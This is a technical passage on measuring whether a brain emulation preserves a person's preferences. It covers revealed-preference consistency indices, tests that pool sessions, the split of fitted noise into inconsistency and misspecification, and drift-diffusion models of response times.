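| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Varian | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The CCEI depends on the worst conflict, so a single slip can determine the score for a whole session. The other two measures better show how widespread the inconsistency is.

A CCEI of 1 doesn't quite guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP. Suppose both prices had been 1 on the first trial, with a budget of 6 tokens. Then (2, 4) and (4, 2) would both have cost 6, so buying (2, 4) would have revealed it to be at least as good as (4, 2). The second trial would still contradict that, but the slightest reduction in the first budget would remove the conflict, so the CCEI would be 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) shows that choosing the budgets suitably makes such ties vanishingly unlikely.

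### Whether the test could have failed

Passing GARP means little if the chooser had hardly any chance to fail on the budgets offered. When one budget line lies entirely above another, no pair of choices from them can conflict. The two lines in the example cross, but choices from them conflict only if each falls on the third of its line that lies inside the other budget. Someone who picked points at random would do this one time in nine.

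That probability is the test's Bronars power, the share of random choosers who violate GARP. Here it is 11%, so random choosers would pass 89% of the time. Power rises quickly with more budgets. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) had people divide money with their best friend at varying prices. They simulated random choosers by resampling the participants' choices, and found a power of 91.8% with 20 budgets and over 99.9% with 40. Someone who is careless on one trial in ten is much harder to detect than these completely random choosers.

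For a chooser who passes, the analyst can also calculate how much the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), a small change indicates a sensitive test and a large one indicates a weak test.

### Pooling the two sessions

In the opening example, one chooser made both choices in one session, and those choices were inconsistent. If instead the person bought (2, 4) before the scan and the emulation bought (4, 2) afterwards, each may have a coherent preference, and the conflict could be due to a change of taste.

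This can happen if each chooser always spends a fixed share of the tokens on the stranger, 80% for the person and 20% for the emulation:

| | Own dollar costs 1, stranger's costs 2 | Own dollar costs 2, stranger's costs 1 | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (2, 4) | (1, 8) | 1 |
| Emulation | (8, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 |
| Both sessions pooled | | | 0.8 |

The choices from each session pass the consistency test separately but fail it when pooled, so no single utility function explains both sessions. This result requires no assumption about the form of either utility function.

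Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, turned this idea into a general method for comparing people. They call two people "revealed different" if their pooled choices are further from consistency than either person's choices alone, by more than some tolerance. They applied the method to 1,182 Dutch adults who had each made 25 investment choices, and needed 131 types to group them so that no two people of the same type were revealed different.

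The tolerance is necessary because the CCEI can only fall or stay the same as choices are added. Even two halves of one person's session will often look worse together than apart. Castillo and Freer prove that a tolerance large enough to prevent false alarms always exists, but it depends on how inconsistent each chooser would be over every possible budget, which nobody observes. With two sessions, the analyst can estimate it from the sessions themselves. Suppose the person and the emulation each answered the same 100 budgets:

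1. Split the budgets at random into two sets of 50. Take the person's answers to one set and the emulation's answers to the other.
2. Record how far the CCEI of the combined 100 answers falls below the lower of the two separate CCEIs. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Do the same using only the person's answers, and then using only the emulation's.
4. Conclude that preferences changed if the drop is clearly larger between the sessions than within either one.

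Every comparison then combines 50 answers with 50 others on the same budgets. Splitting the emulation's answers matters as much as splitting the person's, because an emulation that kept the person's preferences but chose erratically would conflict with its own answers as well as the person's. If the baseline session took several days, the analyst should also split it by day to see how much the person's tastes drifted without a scan.

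The result can be reported as the ratio of the pooled CCEI to the lower of the two separate CCEIs. If these are 0.80 and 0.95, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, so pooling lowers efficiency by 16%. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (2025) uses a similar decomposition for choices over time, in which overall efficiency is the product of consistency within periods and consistency across them.

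Economists more often test whether preferences are stable across groups. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tested whether single people and people in couples have the same preferences, and rejected that hypothesis in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household data. He had to allow for the possibility that people who find partners already differed from those who stay single, a problem that doesn't arise when comparing a person with their own emulation.

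### Changes that the pooled test misses

The test is good at finding large reversals and poor at finding moderate changes. For two choosers who spend fixed shares a and b on the stranger, a conflict between one choice from each can lower the CCEI no further than

√(a × b) + √((1 − a) × (1 − b))

With shares of 80% and 20%, the formula gives 0.8, so the example shows the largest conflict possible for such a pair. A more typical person might spend 30%. If the emulation spent 10%, the formula would give 0.97, even though the emulation had lost two thirds of the person's generosity. Castillo and Freer report that almost 40% of the Dutch sample had a CCEI below 0.9 on their own choices. For these people, ordinary slips would largely hide the change.

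The test also depends on the choice of budgets. With only the two pairs of prices in the example, the emulation of a person who spent 80% on the stranger could cut that share to anything above a third, and their pooled choices would still pass the consistency test. Budgets that cross near the person's usual choices can reveal smaller changes.

The pooled test can also miss a complete change of rule. Suppose the person always bought equal amounts for both, which is (3.33, 3.33) on either budget, and the emulation maximises the total payout by spending everything on whichever dollar is cheaper. Its choices are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The pooled choices satisfy GARP because a chooser who was indifferent between these bundles could have made all of them. An analyst who looked only at the index would miss a change that is obvious from the choices themselves. The pooled test is therefore most useful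 when the choices fail it, and a pass needs support from the fitted weights.

### Taste change can explain almost anything

Even a failed consistency test has more than one explanation. Standard revealed preference methods apply only if tastes stay fixed. *Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) lets tastes change by modelling utility as a fixed base function plus α × (quantity of one good), where α can change in every period. It proves that if the quantity of that good is different in every period, any set of choices is consistent with some series of changes in α.

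So choices alone can't distinguish an inconsistent chooser from one whose taste for a single good changes on every trial. The pooled test avoids this problem by assuming that tastes stay fixed within a session and change only between sessions. That seems reasonable for a person who answers for an hour, but less so for an emulation, in which a fault might make preferences fluctuate from minute to minute.

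Adams and colleagues then look for the smallest taste change that would explain the data, which is more informative than knowing that some change would. In the two-choice example, a change in one taste removes the conflict only if the emulation values an extra dollar for itself at over 1 token more than the person would have, or a dollar for the stranger at over 1 token less. The choices can't distinguish between these accounts because they reveal only the rate of exchange between the two payoffs, but they do show which way that rate moved. Demuynck, Potoms and Rigaux (2024) developed a more general test of direction, X-GARP, which checks whether one chooser wants a particular good more than another does.

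Adams and colleagues applied their method to British smoking between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became relatively more expensive and its dangers better known. They followed six groups defined by education and how much they smoked. Rising prices couldn't fully explain any group's choices, so tastes must also have changed. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated groups lost more of their taste for tobacco. Because the data came from different households each year, the method had to assume that people kept their rank within their group. An analyst with two sessions from the same chooser doesn't need that assumption.

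### Why a high score does not show preserved preferences

GARP places almost no restrictions on what the chooser wants. An emulation that kept every token and one that gave every token away would both score a perfect 1. When Nitsch and colleagues asked 148 people how they had decided, 63 said they had tried to share fairly and 43 said they had tried to maximise the total payout. Either rule can produce perfectly consistent choices, although the two express different values.

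*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) calculated the CCEI of four language models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, on sets of 25 budget decisions. All four scored significantly higher than random choice, and two were more consistent than the human participants. These scores don't show that the models inherited any particular participant's preferences. Similarly, a CCEI of 0.99 shows that an emulation's choices are almost perfectly consistent with one another, but the analyst still has to check whose preferences they express.

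If the person scored 0.88 and the emulation scores 0.99, the higher score may even mean the emulation is a worse copy. Something has removed the person's usual inconsistency, perhaps by replacing their way of choosing with a simpler rule.

### How steady the scores are

Comparing two consistency scores makes sense only if the analyst knows how much such scores vary anyway. Nitsch and colleagues examined this variation in eight data sets with over 1,600 participants in total, covering choices about risk, food and sharing money. In some, people repeated the task, and in others the researchers split one session in half.

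They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. They counted values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, and higher values as good or excellent.

| Data | CCEI | Houtman–Maks |
|---|---|---|
| 53 people, 20 choices, retest in the same session | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| 148 people, 40 choices, retest in the same session | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
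| 97 of those people, retested after five months | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Earlier published data sets | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.69 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover three ways of displaying the same budgets. No result reached the level that counts as good reliability. Reliability was lower when the researchers compared scores across displays, between 0.07 and 0.41 for the CCEI.

Reliability can be low because each score is imprecise or because people differ little from one another. Suppose repeated scores from one person have a standard deviation of 0.05. If people's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, the intraclass correlation is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.90. If those averages have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though each person's scores are as steady as before. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that people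 differ little. Most participants were highly consistent, and letting people revise some of their choices improved neither their consistency nor its reliability.

A low intraclass correlation makes it hard to rank people by rationality using their consistency scores. The scores may still be useful for comparing a person with an emulation, because that comparison depends on how much one chooser's score varies between sessions. In data sets with at least 20 choices per measurement, the typical variation within a person was 15% of the average score for the CCEI and 5% for the Houtman–Maks index.

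Nitsch and colleagues consider this variation small, but it is large enough to hide a modest decline in an emulation. For a person who averages 0.90, 15% is a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the difference between two sessions would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. An emulation that scored 0.75 could easily be the same chooser on a worse day. The corresponding figure for the Houtman–Maks index is about 0.06, so that index is better for this purpose. These figures are averages over many people, and the scores bunch up near 1, so the person's own repeated sessions would be a better guide.

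Nitsch and colleagues also found that a person's own score predicted their next score about half as well as the population average did, so a single baseline CCEI is a poor standard for the emulation to match. In the larger of the two online studies, people became slightly but significantly more consistent the second time. An emulation that remembered the baseline session would have had the same practice, so a small rise in its score would be unsurprising.

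### Splitting lack of fit into two parts

Revealed preference can also show how much of the noise in a fitted model is actual inconsistency. If we fit the linear utility function from earlier, own payoff + w × stranger's payoff, to the person who always buys equal amounts, the best-fitting w is 1, which means that a dollar is worth the same whoever gets it. But someone with those preferences would buy only the cheaper dollars. The bundle (3.33, 3.33) has a utility of 6.67 under this function, which the person could have reached by spending 6.67 tokens on the cheaper dollars. According to the fitted function, the person wastes a third of every budget, so a softmax fit would give a low θ. Yet the person's choices are perfectly consistent, and the whole loss comes from misspecification, because no linear function can represent a taste for equality.

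Halevy and colleagues use this kind of waste to measure how badly a utility function fits. For each choice, they calculate the smallest share of the budget that would have bought the same utility, and then combine the shortfalls into one number. They proved that the lowest value any well-behaved utility function can achieve equals the Varian index. The loss from a particular family of functions therefore splits exactly in two:

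total loss = inconsistency (the Varian index) + misspecification

Inconsistency is the part that no utility function could remove. Misspecification is the extra loss from insisting on the chosen family. Two participants in an investment experiment show how far apart the two can be:

| | Inconsistency | Misspecification | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 320 | 0% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Participant 209 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.6% |

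Participant 209 violated GARP 114 times, and Participant 320 never did. The fitted family nevertheless described Participant 209 much better.

### What fitted noise measures

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, used this split to find out what the noise parameter in a fitted model measures. They combined four studies in which people divided a budget between two assets, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be the one. The participants were 47 students and staff at Berkeley, 1,182 Dutch adults (the sample that Castillo and Freer used), 203 students in Vancouver and 218 kidney donors in Iran. Each made between 22 and 50 choices.

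They fitted a separate model to each person, with one parameter for risk aversion, one for disappointment aversion (extra weight on the worse outcome) and one for noise, σ, which corresponds to 1/θ. To keep σ comparable between people, they divided utility differences by the spread of utility within each budget, much as Wilcox's contextual utility does.

As expected, less consistent people had higher fitted noise. Across 906 people, a CCEI lower by 0.10 went with a σ higher by 0.104, compared with an average σ of 0.20 in the Dutch sample. But σ also rose with misspecification when Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi included it alongside inconsistency in a regression with 770 people. A 0.01 increase in inconsistency went with a 0.019 increase in σ, and a 0.01 increase in misspecification with a 0.023 increase.

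The clearest evidence comes from 208 people whose choices showed no detectable inconsistency. Their fitted noise still varied, and it was 0.027 higher for each 0.01 of misspecification, meaning how poorly the family of utility functions suited them. A standard analysis would describe some of these people as noisy choosers, although a single utility function could perfectly explain each person's choices.

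Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi then estimated the relationship in three of the studies and used it to predict σ for 535 people in the Dutch study. The prediction explained 82% of the variation (R² = 0.816) when it used both components, but only 33% (R² = 0.330) when it used inconsistency alone.

Some of that success is to be expected, because misspecification and σ both measure how badly the same family of functions fits the same choices. But the two calculations use different criteria, and a relationship estimated on students and kidney donors might not have carried over to the Dutch public. For an emulation, the overlap is the important finding, because it confirms that fitted noise mostly tracks total lack of fit.

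Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi used a simulation to vary the two causes separately. Some simulated choosers had preferences that the model could represent. Others followed a fixed rule that it couldn't represent. They secured an equal payment from both assets, up to a limit, then spent whatever was left on the cheaper one. The researchers added just enough randomness to give both kinds of chooser the same CCEI.

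| Simulated chooser | CCEI | Average fitted σ |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences the model can represent | 0.97 | 0.034 |
| Preferences the model can represent | 0.88 | 0.121 |
| Fixed rule outside the model | 0.97 | 0.217 |
| Fixed rule outside the model | 0.88 | 0.279 |

The rule-follower with a CCEI of 0.97 looked noisier than the chooser with a CCEI of 0.88 whose preferences the model could represent. The kind of chooser the model could represent had a true disappointment aversion of 1.47, but the average estimate was 1.23 with little randomness and 1.08 with more. A value of 1 means no disappointment aversion, so noise alone made a real preference almost disappear from the estimates.

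All of this evidence comes from one family of utility functions and one kind of task. The estimation also failed to converge for over 40% of the participants, although including them made little difference to the results. A more worrying problem is that a person's fitted noise evidently depends on technical choices, such as how the analyst divides a continuous budget into a list of options. When Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi used evenly spaced options in two of the studies, the new σ estimates correlated at only 0.56 with the original ones, though the main relationships held. The two sessions therefore need identical treatment, including in how the budget is divided.

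### Reading a rise in fitted noise

If an emulation's fitted noise is well above the person's, its cognition may have deteriorated, as there is some evidence linking noise to cognitive ability. Among 777 people in the Dutch and Iranian studies, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a cognitive test had a σ lower by 0.031, but their preference parameters were no different. When Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi took the CCEI into account, the difference in σ shrank to 0.007. Cognitive ability therefore seems to be related mainly to the part of fitted noise that reflects inconsistency.

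The analyst should split the lack of fit in both sessions before drawing conclusions about cognition. The table shows two hypothetical emulations of the same person. The last column applies the regression estimates from the 770 people. Those estimates describe differences between people and may not hold exactly for one chooser measured twice.

| | Inconsistency | Misspecification | Predicted rise in σ |
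|---|---|---|---|
| Person, baseline session | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| Emulation, less consistent | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Emulation, different rule | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The second emulation has the larger rise in fitted noise, yet it chooses as consistently as the person did. It may have acquired a motive that the utility function leaves out, in which case its values have changed but it is still as reliable as before. The analyst can check by looking for a pattern in the choices and refitting both sessions with a broader function. If the extra noise disappears, it came from the omitted motive rather than from less reliable choices.

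It is reasonable to suspect degraded cognition in the first emulation, but preferences that fluctuated during the session would produce the same result. The split also doesn't rule out cognitive problems in the second emulation. A chooser who could no longer keep track of prices might spend half the tokens on each person every time. That rule satisfies GARP perfectly, so the loss of ability would appear only as misspecification, or as a new preference if the fitted family included the rule.

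## Using response times

Two emulations can have the same low θ for different reasons. One may weigh the options poorly, while the other weighs them well but answers too soon. Their choices would look alike, but their response times would differ, and a computer can record those with no extra work.

### From evidence to a choice

The drift-diffusion model explains choices and response times together. It treats each decision as a sequence of steps:

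1. The chooser reads the two options.
2. A running total of evidence starts at zero. Positive values favour one option and negative values favour the other.
3. The total changes continuously. It moves by v per second on average (the drift rate), with random jolts whose size is s (the diffusion noise).
4. When the total reaches +a, the chooser settles on the first option. When it reaches −a, the chooser settles on the second. The distance a is the boundary.
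5. The chooser carries out the response, for example by pressing a key.

Steps 1 and 5 make up the non-decision time. Psychologists first used the model to study memory and perception, and *The Drift Diffusion Model*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how its use spread to choices based on preference. The entry also describes neural activity that builds up noisily to a threshold just before a decision, much like the process in the model.

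For choices based on preference, the drift is proportional to the utility difference, v = k·ΔU, where k is the rate at which the chooser turns a difference in utility into evidence. With no initial leaning towards either option, the probability of choosing the first option and the mean decision time are

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When the options are equally good, v is zero and the mean decision time is a²/s².

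The first formula is the softmax rule with θ = 2ka/s², so a fall in θ could come from a change in k, a or s. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) also notes that the model reduces to the logit when the analyst ignores the times. The table gives times in seconds and starts with a chooser for whom v, a and s are all 1.

| | v | a | s² | Takes the preferred option | Mean decision time |
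|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chooser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Half the drift | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Doubled s² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Half the boundary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

All three changes halve θ, so choices alone can't distinguish them, but response times can. Responses are slower when drift is weaker, faster when stronger noise pushes the process to a boundary by chance, and fastest when the boundary is closer. The repairs would also differ. An emulation with a low boundary might recover its old reliability if told to take longer over each answer, whereas one with low drift would gain less from waiting.

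### Why the analyst has to fix the noise

Evidence, like utility, has no natural unit. Doubling v, a and s together changes neither the choices nor the times, so the analyst has to fix one of them, usually s. *Testing the drift-diffusion model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2020) sets s to 1 and proves that the data then determine the drift and the boundary uniquely, provided the drift isn't zero. Other papers set s to 0.1, and some use a for the full distance between the two boundaries, which is twice the a used here. Published values therefore have to be converted before they can be compared.

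With s = 1 and a constant boundary, two summary numbers are enough for a rough fit. Let L be the log-odds of taking the preferred option. Let R be the share of preferred choices minus the share of other choices, divided by the mean decision time. Since L equals 2va and R equals v/a,

v = √(L × R / 2) and a = √(L / (2R))

For the chooser with doubled s², L is 1 and R is 0.46 / 0.46 = 1. The fit gives 0.71 for both v and a, so the analyst would report a 29% drop in both drift and boundary, although only the noise changed. A chooser who really had gathered evidence less effectively and answered more hastily would produce the same data. Response times therefore identify v and a only relative to s, and no behavioural experiment can show that s stayed the same.

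### Separating taste from haste

A change of taste affects the drift on some items more than on others, as the two money-division items used earlier show. The chooser can give up $2 to give the stranger $6 in item 1 or $2 in item 2. Setting k to 0.5 and both a and s to 1 reproduces the person's original θ of 1.

| | Accepts item 1 | Accepts item 2 | Mean time, item 1 | Mean time, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
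| Person | 73% | 27% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Emulation, less generous (w = 0.417) | 62% | 24% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Emulation, k halved | 62% | 38% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Emulation, s² doubled | 62% | 38% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Emulation, a halved | 62% | 38% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The less generous emulation responds more slowly than the person did on item 1, which is harder for it, and faster on item 2, which is easier. These differences are small, and the choices on item 2 are better evidence of the change in taste. Response times are more useful for separating the three noisier emulations.

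Response times only partly solve the apathy problem, in which an emulation cares half as much about everything. Halving every utility has the same effect on the drift as halving k, so we still can't distinguish loss of interest from poor use of evidence. If the drifts are unchanged and only the boundary has fallen, neither directly explains the change.

An indirect link is still possible, because the boundary may depend on how much the chooser has at stake. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models someone who doesn't yet know how good each option is and loses a fixed amount of utility for every second spent finding out. This chooser has less reason to keep thinking when the outcome matters less. An emulation that had lost interest in money might therefore also become hasty.

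### The emulation's clock

The comparison also depends on whose seconds the analyst counts. Suppose an emulation decides exactly as the person did, but its computer runs it c times slower than real time. Per second on the wall clock, its drift is v/c and its noise variance is s²/c, while the boundary is still a. The fitting software assumes the usual s, so it has to multiply everything by √c to bring the noise back up to that value:

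fitted drift = (v/c) × √c = v/√c

fitted boundary = a × √c

The product of the two is still va, so the choice probabilities stay the same, while the mean decision time grows by a factor of c. With c = 4 and the original chooser from the first table, the fit gives a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. An analyst who overlooked the slow computer would conclude that the emulation takes in evidence half as well as the person and compensates by being twice as cautious. At the 65-fold slowdown of the human-scale simulation mentioned at the start, a perfect emulation would appear to have an eighth of the person's drift and eight times the boundary.

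A smaller clock error could change the diagnosis. In the first table, the three less reliable choosers have mean times of 0.92, 0.46 and 0.23, each half of the one before. Their decision-time distributions also have the same shape, because the shape depends only on va/s². If the analyst misjudged the emulation's speed by a factor of two, halved drift would look exactly like doubled noise. If the speed were completely unknown, the analyst could not use the times to distinguish the three explanations.

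The analyst should measure time inside the emulation by counting simulation steps and multiplying by the simulated length of each step. Non-decision time needs separate treatment, because an emulation might receive the question as data instead of reading a screen and might answer without a physical movement. Suppose the person and the emulation both take 0.76 seconds to decide, but the person needs another 0.40 seconds to read and respond and the emulation needs only 0.10. Subtracting the person's 0.40 from the emulation's total of 0.86 would give a decision time of 0.46 seconds instead of 0.76. The fitted drift would be 28% too high and the fitted boundary 22% too low.

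Standard software estimates non-decision time from the response times. Fudenberg and colleagues' theory can accommodate a constant delay, but they suspect that a randomly varying delay can't be separated from the decision process without restricting the shape of the boundary. The engineers could avoid some of this difficulty by logging when the question reaches the emulation's senses and when a motor command leaves its brain.

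### Preferences that vary between trials

So far the drift on a given item has been constant, but if preferences fluctuate, it varies from trial to trial. Suppose a and s are 1, and the drift on an item is 2 in half of the trials and 0 in the others. The drift still averages 1, but the chooser takes the preferred option 74% of the time, compared with 88% when the drift is always 1. The mean decision time falls only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.74. Simulations in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) also show lower accuracy and little change in mean times.

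The two-number fit gives this chooser a drift of 0.58 and a boundary of 0.90. The analyst would report that the drift had fallen by more than 40%, even though its average hadn't changed.

Response times for the less common answers help show whether the drift or the starting point varies between trials. With a constant drift and an unbiased starting point, decisions for either option take equally long on average. In the example with fluctuating drift, decisions for the preferred option average 0.66 seconds and decisions against it average 0.98 seconds. *Model Complexity in Diffusion Modeling* (Lerche and Voss, 2016) explains that trials with a high drift are fast and produce few errors, so most errors come from the slow trials with a low drift. Variation in the starting point makes errors faster than correct responses on average, because starting close to the wrong boundary makes errors both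 more frequent and faster.

Slow minority answers don't prove that preferences fluctuate. In the model by Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, the boundary shrinks over time because a chooser who is still undecided after a long time is probably choosing between two options of similar value. Late answers therefore rest on less evidence and are more often wrong, even if preferences are steady.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average drift when drifts vary. The paper considers language models trained on ratings by many anonymous people, each of whom may give only one answer, but the same mathematics applies to a single chooser whose drift varies from trial to trial. The method first estimates the boundary from the response times alone, relying mostly on the fastest answers, because their rarity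 depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. It then weights each choice based on its response time and averages the weighted choices. If the boundary is known, this average is unbiased for any distribution of drifts.

In tests on simulated data and on an experiment about choosing between money now and money later, the method did as well as a version that knew the boundary in advance, while the error of a method that used only choices stopped shrinking as data accumulated. For an emulation with fluctuating preferences, this would be an improvement on the ordinary softmax fit. But the method assumes a single boundary for every answer, and because it relies on the fastest responses, it is sensitive to accidental key presses and badly measured motor delays.

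### Revealing a preference without a noise rule

Everything above depends on the drift-diffusion model. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, asked what an analyst could learn without assuming a particular shape for the noise. They define a preference by the average utility difference between two options. Noise can raise or lower the difference on any given occasion.

Without response times, we can't infer the average utility difference between two options from choices unless we make assumptions about the noise. Someone who takes the generous division in 62% of repeats may still prefer the selfish one on average. The generous division could be better by 1 unit of utility in those 62% of repeats and worse by 3 units in the other 38%. The average difference is then 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 3 = −0.52, which favours the selfish division. The softmax rule excludes this possibility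 only because it assumes symmetric noise.

Response times can exclude it too, if larger utility differences produce faster choices. Moments of strong preference for the selfish division would then lead to quick selfish choices. If the selfish choices aren't especially quick, the analyst can reject that explanation. Let p be the share of generous choices, and let F(t) be the proportion of choices of a given kind that the chooser has completed by time t. The generous division is revealed preferred if, for every t,

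F_selfish(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_generous(t)

In other words, the chooser must have given at least as many generous answers as selfish ones by every deadline the analyst could pick. The table shows two hypothetical emulations that each answered the same question 100 times.

| Answers completed within | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation C, generous | 15 | 40 | 55 | 62 |
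| Emulation C, selfish | 5 | 18 | 30 | 38 |
| Emulation D, generous | 5 | 30 | 52 | 62 |
| Emulation D, selfish | 15 | 28 | 34 | 38 |

Emulations C and D have the same overall rate, but only C meets the condition at all four deadlines. D fails at the one-second deadline, so we can't tell from its choices which division it prefers.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate the danger of assuming symmetry with a choice between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. As in Bhatia and Loomes's example, the chooser's α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. This chooser takes the sure amount 60% of the time, even though the gamble's average utility is higher by 0.05. If response times followed the utility differences, the fastest choices would all be for the gamble, and the condition would correctly fail to reveal a preference for the sure amount. However, the result depends on the unit of money, because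 the example averages utility over different exponents. If 20 counts as one unit, the sure amount has the higher average utility.

The assumption that easier choices are faster has broad support. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which people compared numbers, chose favourite colours, and made decisions about risk and delay. Random variation in response times is harmless under fairly general conditions if it is unrelated to the utilities. Impulsive answers are a bigger problem, because someone can answer instantly without a strong preference. An artificial system that used the same amount of computation on every question would provide no usable response times.

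This method is most useful for an emulation when a preference has reversed. If the person's response times reveal a preference for the generous division on some item and the emulation's reveal a preference for the selfish division, no change in noise can explain the difference. When both reveal the same preference, the emulation may still be much less generous than the person was. The condition also adds nothing if the simplest drift-diffusion model is correct, because both options then have the same distribution of decision times and the condition holds for whichever one the chooser picks more often.

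A second result could fill a gap in the baseline session. Suppose the person took division A over C in 90% of repeats and B over C in 70%, but never chose between A and B. If the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair, the analyst can predict that missing choice without knowing what the shape is:

1. Find the time by which the person had completed 1 / (2 × 0.70) = 71% of their choices of B over C.
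2. Find the share of their choices of A over C that they had completed by the same time. Suppose it is 88%.
3. Multiply this by the 90%. The person would have taken A over B about 0.90 × 0.88 = 79% of the time.

The emulation can then answer the question the person was never asked. However, both results require full distributions of response times, so the person must have answered the same few questions many times. A good baseline session consists mostly of distinct questions.

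### How much the times improve the estimates

Response times help most where choices help least. When one option is much better, the chooser nearly always takes it, and one more such choice reveals little about the drift. The time it took still does. If the drift-diffusion model is exactly right and the analyst already knows the boundary and the non-decision time, each trial supplies the following information about the drift (with a and s both 1):

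| Drift | Takes the preferred option | Choices alone needed to match 100 choices with times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 181 |
| 2 | 98% | 682 |

When the drift is zero, response time adds no information about the drift, but it does help estimate the boundary. A mix of easy and hard items therefore suits this analysis. The gains will be smaller in practice because the analyst has to estimate the other parameters from the same data.

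Echenique and colleagues tested the benefit of using response times on data from an existing experiment, in which participants chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. For each participant, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times improved the predictions over a fit to choices alone. It also raised the estimated discount factors, making people appear more patient. An analyst who used response times for only one of two sessions could therefore create an apparent change in patience.

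The parameter that corresponds most closely to θ remains hard to estimate. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which people make two choices in a row and learn which ones lead to money. They used simulated choosers to compare softmax and drift-diffusion versions of their learning model. In the fullest softmax version, only one parameter had a correlation above 0.6 between its true and recovered values. In the drift-diffusion versions, several parameters had correlations above 0.90. The multiplier that turns value differences into drift (k in the notation used here) was recovered only moderately to poorly, though better than the inverse temperature.

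Their results also show how response times can mislead. When they fitted the model to data from 23 people, it predicted response times well for the second choice in each pair but not for the first. They attribute this to the task's design. Whatever the cause, some of the time before the first choice must have reflected something other than the process in the model.

### How many trials the model needs

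*Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* reports that about 100 trials give fairly reliable drift rates in the basic model, and that reliability doesn't improve beyond about 500. *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses* gives a minimum of around 48 trials for very simple models and recommends 200 for most purposes, or more if people sometimes guess. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a 2026 review, reports that published experiments have used from fewer than 100 trials per person to several thousand.

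Letting parameters vary between trials makes recovery harder. Lerche and Voss simulated choosers whose drift, starting point and non-decision time all varied, in sessions of 24 to 5,000 trials, and then fitted models of different complexity. Simpler models usually recovered the main parameters better than the full seven-parameter model, even though the full model had generated the data. With maximum likelihood, the most common fitting method, the best choice was usually a model that wrongly assumed a constant drift and starting point.

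They found the same with 105 people who did a word-recognition task and a picture-memory task twice, a week apart. The simpler models gave more similar estimates across the two weeks than the full model did. In matching simulations with two of the three fitting methods, the full model did as well as the simpler ones only at 5,000 trials.

In the comparison with an emulation, drift variability is the parameter that would reveal fluctuating preferences, but it is among the hardest to recover. At ten seconds a choice, 5,000 trials would take the person about 14 hours. A sensible compromise is to use the simpler model for the main comparison, then check directly whether minority answers are slower in each session. If they have become much slower in the emulation, the analyst should hesitate before reporting a lower drift.

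The recommended trial numbers come mainly from tasks with correct answers, in which the drift takes only one or two values. In a session of money divisions, nearly every item has its own drift. The analyst has to link these drifts through the utility function, so a mistake in that function will distort them as well. The analyst should therefore include response times when simulating pairs of sessions before the scan.

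### Testing whether the model fits

If the drift-diffusion model is wrong for either chooser, its parameters may not mean what their names suggest. Fudenberg and colleagues devised a test for a single question that the chooser answers many times. It allows the boundary to change during a decision:

1. Estimate how often the chooser takes the preferred option among answers given at each response time.
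2. Calculate the drift from how lopsided these choices are and how long they take on average.
3. Calculate the boundary at each moment by dividing the log-odds of the choice at that moment by twice the drift.
4. Simulate decision times from this drift and boundary, and compare their distribution with the observed one.

For the original chooser in the first table, the log-odds are 2 at every response time and the drift is 1, so the boundary is a constant 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. The analyst would reject the model if the observed times had a different distribution from the one implied by this drift and boundary, even if the average time matched.

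For choices based on preference, the model must also be consistent across questions. Swapping the left and right options must make no difference, and every pair must have the same boundary. The drifts must also add up. If the drift is 0.5 for A over B and 0.3 for B over C, it must be 0.8 for A over C. This test is similar to the GARP test but more demanding, because it checks the sizes of the preferences as well as their order.

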